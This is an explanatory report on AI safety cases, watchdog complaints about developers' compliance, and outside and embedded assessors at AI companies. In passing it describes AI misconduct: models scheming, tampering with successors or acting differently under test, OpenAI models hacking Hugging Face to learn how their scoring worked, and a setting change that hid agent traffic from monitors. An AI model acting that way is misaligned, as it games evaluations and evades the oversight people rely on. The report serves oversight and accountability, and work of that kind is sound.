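On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases that cover training. According to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

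*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, for which they look for flaws in the safety case and estimate the risk separately. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. The leader in charge of the run is responsible for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews. Auditors should have enough access to check the case, and OpenAI should publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

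The dissent report would have been useful on the Nimrod, where QinetiQ's staff only had to sign the safety case, because nobody can write a dissent without reading the case. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI, and the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. A few weeks later, it dismissed the three researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases program, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

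In November OpenAI described safeguards for later stages as well. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* requires staff to complete one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release.

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which assess the dangers from its current models and explain why it considers those dangers acceptable. It gives outside reviewers a private version with more evidence. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to testing its models against "critical capability levels". These levels cover misuse, AI that speeds up AI research, and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend. The company describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

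### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI places similar duties on the companies that sign it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company intends to comply with both. For each model the framework covers, OpenAI promises a report on the risks and a written justification for accepting them. The justification, which is close to a safety case, will include foreseeable conditions under which it might fail. OpenAI will consider updating the reports on its most capable models every six months. It says it "may" consult outside experts but does not commit to it.

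An offshore operator must wait for a regulator to accept its safety case before starting production. Gallagher complains that the American laws and the EU code leave AI companies to write the substance of their rules and to check their own compliance. Illinois has since required outside audits, but they will not start until 2028.

### The Midas Project's allegation

Gallagher wrote for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety promises. In September 2026 the group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) explains the complaint in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI's framework describes risk tiers, but the company had published no tiers for its three major releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the newer models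 under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

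Both sides can cite the framework's wording. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and defines none for harmful manipulation. But it also says that it reviews the tiers in each category before accepting a model's risks, and that it documents the results. Outsiders cannot tell from the published reports whether it did this for Astra. If a court sided with the Midas Project, the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation. Earlier in the year, Gallagher put OpenAI's value at $730 billion.

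The Midas Project has similar complaints about other releases:

- OpenAI rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model "High" for cybersecurity, which the watchdog says should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its rule was ambiguous and was meant only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability.
- Google released a much improved version of its Deep Think mode without publishing new risk evaluations. It said that the mode ran on an older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done more tests. A week later it released a newer model, which the watchdog suspects had been running Deep Think all along.
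- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week later it released one that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

In each case, the company that wrote the rule also interpreted it, in a way that allowed the release. Google's first answer resembles Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to an existing system. But the Midas Project looks for broken promises, so its list would not include cases where a company read an ambiguous rule strictly. Nobody has published a count of both strict and lenient readings.

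### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They argued that the model lacked the ability to do so even if its goals were bad, rather than trying to prove that its goals were good.

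The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness is an understanding of what it is and the circumstances in which it is working.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, as its results on a set of test tasks indicate.

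If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm. The second premise requires the model to lack only one ability, but how strongly the tests support it depends on whether they could fail for the same reason. Suppose testers are 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If the two judgments are independent, the chance that it has both abilities is only 1%. But if a single mistake, such as using tasks too unlike real work, could spoil both sets of tests, the chance could be as high as 10%.

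The first premise rests on a comparison with employees. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those few people to succeed. If the comparison is wrong, even reliable test results don't establish the conclusion.

### What six outside reviewers found

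*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attempt to find faults in this argument. Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

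The reviewers could not tell what counted as "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had said that the definition was for society to decide. The reviewers had to define it themselves as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. A safety case without such a threshold is hard to prove wrong, because its author can always reply that an accident was not severe enough.

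The reviewers also could not tell where the model would be used. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean its own researchers or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run Search, Android and Gmail. It was unclear whether "the model" included tools or long-term memory. Public documents did not show whether the company had relied on the case when deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research.

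To test the first premise, the reviewers looked for severe harm that required no stealth. In two cases, one faulty change got past ordinary controls and caused such harm. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

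Knight Capital's loss was well below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could also reply that both events were accidents, whereas its case was about deliberate scheming. But if ordinary checks can miss a bad change that nobody was trying to hide, it is hard to see why a deliberate one would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. The CrowdStrike incident alone therefore casts serious doubt on the premise.

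The reviewers were more positive about the tests. They thought the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

Many of these problems had been obvious to at least one reviewer on a first reading, before the months of structured work began. A developer could therefore learn a lot from a quick review by experienced outside readers. A thorough review is harder to fit in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model earns $100 million a week and a reviewer costs $2,000 a day. Six people working one day a week for 13 weeks would cost $156,000, but waiting for them would cost $1.3 billion. If they could work full-time, they would finish in 13 working days, and the cost of waiting would fall to $260 million. The developer could avoid most of that too by letting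 them start before the model was ready.

The review of Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared about 11 months after the safety case, too late to influence the model's release. DeepMind had expected the safety case's argument to hold for successors released within four months, so the review also came after that period.

### Interest or an immature field?

Barrett and colleagues warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a safety case that a developer writes for itself. But they conclude that the gaps in DeepMind's case reflect the state of the field and are not peculiar to the company. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, likewise call the debate about safety cases for advanced AI "nascent".

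An author's interest is a more plausible explanation for a gap when the author had the missing information, could easily have added it and benefited from leaving it out.

| Gap | Could DeepMind have filled it in 2025? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of severe harm | Yes, by choosing a threshold | Reluctance to commit itself, or a belief that society should choose |
| Unclear deployment | Yes, from its own plans | Secrecy, or the habits of a research paper |
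| Comparison with employees | Partly, by looking at past accidents | Too much confidence in a convenient premise |
| Weak link between tests and real use | Probably not | Immature methods |
| No numerical target for acceptable risk | Only with much guesswork | Immature methods |

DeepMind could have defined severe harm without better science, as OpenAI's 2026 framework does with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. But DeepMind also published the tests for others to use and listed several objections to its own argument, which an author trying to hide weaknesses would be unlikely to do. The reviewers praised it for both. If the case was only a research paper, there was also less commercial reason to favor a particular answer. The omissions are a reason to ask DeepMind for more information, but they are weak evidence that its interests changed the conclusion.

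The reviewers have a stake too, though a smaller one. Robin Bloomfield helped develop the method they used, and their paper recommends it. They also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, which is a good way to find faults but makes a favorable report unlikely.

### What METR confirmed and disputed

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined one part of the company's August report. The reviewers saw Anthropic's internal version but no other evidence. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. This is only mildly reassuring, because the public would not have seen a review that Anthropic had vetoed.

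METR had much more access when it reviewed the section on automated research, which considers how much AI is speeding up AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

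The dispute was over a small difference. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

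Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, so it was not false. But it left out a doubt that the company had written down, and the omission made the models look further from the threshold. This omission concerns disclosure, one of the five points where an interest can influence a safety case. METR's agreement that the risk was low supports Anthropic's overall conclusion.

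The public cannot check that agreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

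METR does not always examine whether a company has followed its own policy. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release, under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR said it was not trying to verify claims about any threshold in Anthropic's policies, but a reader who saw only that an outside evaluator had tested the model might assume that METR had verified them.

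### The developers' best defense

Developers can argue that nobody else could write a useful safety case in time. A model may change every few weeks, and much of the evidence comes from inside the training process. Buhl and colleagues think developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough, and people who cannot explain this should not be training the next model. Cullen made the same argument about oil platforms. Even Gallagher accepts there was a reasonable case for letting the companies lead, because they understood their systems best and regulation could not keep pace.

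AI developers also have an advantage in timing. BAE Systems' analysts came too late to influence the Nimrod's design, but OpenAI's guidelines call for a safety case before a training run continues, when the company can still change or cancel the run. An outside author who arrived shortly before release would have the same problem as the consultants Haddon-Cave criticized.

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case agree with developers that organizations should write their own safety cases. They recommend that organizations also take responsibility for those cases, in a culture that does not punish people for raising problems. They want outsiders to challenge the case and, where a developer must keep evidence secret, to see that evidence under controlled access.

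This is a good argument for having developers write the safety case, but not for making them its only judges. Although a developer's knowledge helps it explain why a model is safe, that knowledge does not make its executives impartial about whether the explanation is good enough.

### How to tell whether authors bend their conclusions

Honest mistakes in an immature field should make some models look safer than they are and others more dangerous. If developers' interests bias their safety cases, most of the mistakes should make models look safer. To test for this, researchers could collect the predictions in developers' safety cases, such as DeepMind's prediction that its argument would hold for four months, and later check how accurate they were.

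Researchers could also look at results close to a threshold. In Gujarat, auditors under the old rules reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. Anthropic's 1.97 was just under two, and xAI later released a model that scored 49% on the lying test, just under its limit of 50%. Two results are too few to show bias, but a larger set could. If 20 results near a threshold were each equally likely, without bias, to fall on either side, the chance of 15 or more falling on the convenient side would be about 2%. Researchers would still have to check whether developers had got under the limits by making their models safer, which is what the limits are for.

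Researchers could also adapt Herpfer and Maturana's test of credit ratings to check whether a developer is less likely to say that a model has crossed a threshold when saying so would delay an important release. OpenAI's treatment of Astra would be evidence against that pattern, and its reading of the rule for GPT-5.3-Codex might be evidence for it.

The most direct test would be to give an outside team the same evidence as the developer's own team and ask both to write a safety case independently. The outsiders might be more worried simply because they knew less, so the teams should then exchange drafts and revise their estimates. If the outsiders had missed something, they would probably move toward the developer's view. If a gap remained, and kept appearing with different teams, it would be harder to explain by the outsiders' lack of knowledge.

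OpenAI could produce some of this evidence with little extra work. It already asks in its guidelines for someone outside the training team to estimate the risk separately. If it kept both that estimate and the team's own for every run, researchers could later compare them with what the models did.

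## Can assessors placed inside AI companies be independent?

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case worked largely from public documents and could not tell where the company would use the model. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access to its systems and staff, could have asked the company's employees. But an assessor who needs the company's permission to enter the building, open a file or interview an engineer may find it harder to publish unwelcome findings.

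### Why testing the finished model was too little

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model. And a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

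In July 2026, Apollo Research reported finding no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with (*Scheming research*). The same month, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face during internal testing, an incident that even a perfect test of a finished product could not have prevented.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the policy institute GovAI, describes what an insider can find. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting mislabeled an agent's traffic, which made the monitors much less likely to examine it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

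### What the companies promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. They would have ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from their reports, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavorable. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". The heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

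Charnock and colleagues compare placing assessors inside AI companies to inspection in other industries. The American nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. But those inspectors work for the government under powers set by law, whereas an AI company invites its assessors and negotiates what they may do.

### OpenAI's first four assessors

OpenAI named its first embedded assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the assessors' announcements with OpenAI's text, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

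| Assessor | Time and staff | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which specializes in scheming | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Interpretability researchers | Training runs, to monitor and debug them and improve alignment | The insides of models, through Goodfire's own platform |
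| METR | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then the monitoring of models | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |

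If Apollo's six people work full-time, they will spend 24 person-months on the job. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case spent about four.

OpenAI says assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and discussions with the engineers responsible. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is more modest, saying that Transluce will see information outside evaluators have generally not had, but that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Both descriptions can be accurate, because "some" can be a small share of the resources OpenAI's researchers use.

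### Scope, staff and money

METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how any refusals affected its conclusions, although readers may not learn what the withheld material contained.

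Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for the people it sends. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are reasonable grounds for rejecting someone. But a company could probably use one of those grounds to keep out its sharpest critic.

Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI usually offers more. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. METR also accepts free access and computing credits from the companies it evaluates. But even an unpaid assessor depends on the company's goodwill for future access.

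Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that helps debug a training run is poorly placed to certify that the run went well.

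Apollo has a milder version of the same problem. It has worked with OpenAI to study a training method meant to reduce scheming, and will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their developers. That experience should help Apollo find faults, but Apollo may be slower to suspect a method it helped to study.

OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period can support independence if assessors have to wait before joining the company they assessed, because they then have less reason to soften a report in the hope of a job. A wait before joining a rival serves a different purpose, which is to protect the company's secrets. Charnock and colleagues point to American banking, where some senior examiners may not accept pay from a bank for a year after supervising it. They also suggest rotating assessors, or having their colleagues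 outside the company review the findings.

### What employees say

Under the terms Apollo describes, it cannot publish information from an informal conversation with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This would apply if, for example, an engineer mentioned over lunch that a monitor had failed. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

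The rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken and a formal statement commits the company to a version of events that outsiders can later hold against it. But the rule also lets the company decide whether to confirm facts that embarrass it.

Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI says they can ask to speak to more people.

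Suppose two employees out of 100 know about a serious fault, and the company approves 20 of the 100 for interviews. Even if it chose the 20 at random, there would be a 64% chance that neither of the two was among them. Either could still come forward, but not confidentially.

### Does OpenAI have a veto?

OpenAI's earlier contracts required outside testers to submit their work for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication", according to extracts the company published in November 2025. OpenAI could therefore block a paper by not replying.

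A year later, the assessors describe looser terms. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo says OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Both assessors can explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Under these terms, OpenAI cannot veto either report as a whole.

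Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which can keep important findings out of its reports. Suppose it finds that an internal model deceives its testers and a released model does not. It could publish only the second result, which would be true but would mislead readers about what was happening inside the company. This restriction is particularly awkward because the danger from internal models was a main reason for putting assessors inside companies.

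Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members could act on what the public cannot see. The committee can also hear disputes over access and redactions after OpenAI's executives have considered them. But the final appeal is then to a committee of OpenAI's own foundation rather than to an independent arbitrator like the one in the MOD's 2007 standard.

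Apollo calls its freedom to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". This improves on the 2025 extracts, which kept the contract's terms confidential. A reader who knows that OpenAI withheld the monitoring records can at least give less weight to a favorable conclusion about monitoring.

### A broken promise or a first step

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, but he knows the subject well because he was the company's technical contact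 for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

Mowshowitz agrees with the critics that the program does not meet Altman's commitment, but welcomes it because it is voluntary and the partners are credible. He adds that OpenAI presents the program as fulfilling a separate agreement, the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's commitment. Transluce calls its pilot a first step and says that it and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027.

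The critics are right on the facts. Transluce itself says it does not have employee-like access, and an employee does not usually need permission to speak to a colleague. The terms OpenAI offers next year will make it easier to judge whether it has abandoned the pledge or is working toward it.

### What GovAI and Apollo recommend

| Charnock and colleagues recommend | What the assessors at OpenAI have |
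|---|---|
| The same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers | Selected models, records and staff |
| More access on request, unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse | Transluce can ask, and OpenAI decides |
| Continuous assessment | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Detailed public reports at least every quarter | Two reports from Apollo, and one from Transluce's pilot |
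| Narrow redaction rights, with the assessor in editorial control | Close to this for Apollo; broader for Transluce, which also cannot publish on internal-only models |
| Serious concerns go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to government | Transluce can go to the board's safety committee |

The largest gaps are in access and time. Continuous assessment matters because a company can change its models, monitors and permissions the week after a visit. It would also cost more and give assessors longer to grow attached to the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues think keeping up with a company's changes outweighs both drawbacks while AI is advancing this fast.

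Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. Apollo's pilot follows this design with four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

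This design suits safety cases and makes failure easy to recognize, since a single confirmed attempt would refute the third claim. The second claim is weaker because a model may pass a test by recognizing that it is a test. An assessor who checks only the developer's claims may also miss hazards those claims don't cover. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to have enough freedom to look for such hazards.

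*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's priorities, which begin with independent review of its safety cases. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound and whether the team followed the conditions in the case. OpenAI also wants companies to have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit, but a delay of several months could leave the public reading about a model that the company had already replaced.

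Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Under the terms Transluce lists, it can complain to the board's committee but cannot delay a training run or a release.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the fullest embedded assessment published so far. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It took no payment but used free computing credits. It interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on models, staffing and computing power. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*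 (2026). METR had much more access than a visitor normally would, but less than the ongoing access Amodei pledged.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The exact number matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate, provided AI is plausibly the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, while Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study or see the unredacted report.

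Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic redacted parts of the report, although METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and suggests that Congress ask for the full version.

OpenAI had also let assessors work inside the company before November. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, planned to spend two days there investigating the Hugging Face attack but stayed for six. They could not question the model involved, and they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of the evidence. Their report still identified one of the models' main motives, a drive to understand how the software that scored them worked. OpenAI could redact any non-public information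 beyond an agreed description of the work.

Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced an embedded program, but Google took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. The companies decided which non-public facts the report could include, but METR did not need their approval to publish it. Charnock and colleagues note that METR removed some supporting context without marking every omission.

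### Signs that an assessor is independent

Publishing an unfavorable finding in full is evidence of an assessor's independence, because a captive assessor would probably not do it. METR has come close to doing this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and wrote that it did not "adequately support its conclusion". METR's criticisms included the size and wording of a staff survey on which Anthropic relied. The criticism did not end the relationship, since Anthropic gave METR much deeper access in August. But in May METR was reviewing a document, and a company might be less tolerant of an assessor who found that its monitors had been switched off.

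Willingness to withhold an opinion is another good sign. In February, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

A delayed release would be stronger evidence that an assessor's findings matter. The report should state when the assessor told the company about the problem, so that readers can tell whether the finding caused the delay or the company was already running late. A company could also show that it stopped a training run, repaired a monitor or withdrew a claim from its safety case in response to a finding. If no finding ever changes anything, the models may be safe, or the assessors may be looking only where the company expects them to find nothing.

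Counting redactions could help show whether a company removes evidence from unfavorable findings more often than from favorable ones. Suppose assessors reported 20 findings of each kind, and the company redacted evidence from 4 favorable findings and 12 unfavorable ones. If redactions had nothing to do with whether a finding was favorable, at least 12 of the 16 redacted findings would be unfavorable only about 1% of the time. The company might still have an innocent explanation, since a newly discovered security flaw is both unfavorable and dangerous to publish. OpenAI's safety committee could check by comparing the public report with Transluce's complete one, which it will have.

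The follow-up that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027 will be another test. If the pilot produces a critical report and OpenAI still grants the broader access it has discussed, other assessors will have less reason to fear losing their place if they criticize a company. Broader access after a favorable report would reveal much less about how OpenAI treats its critics.
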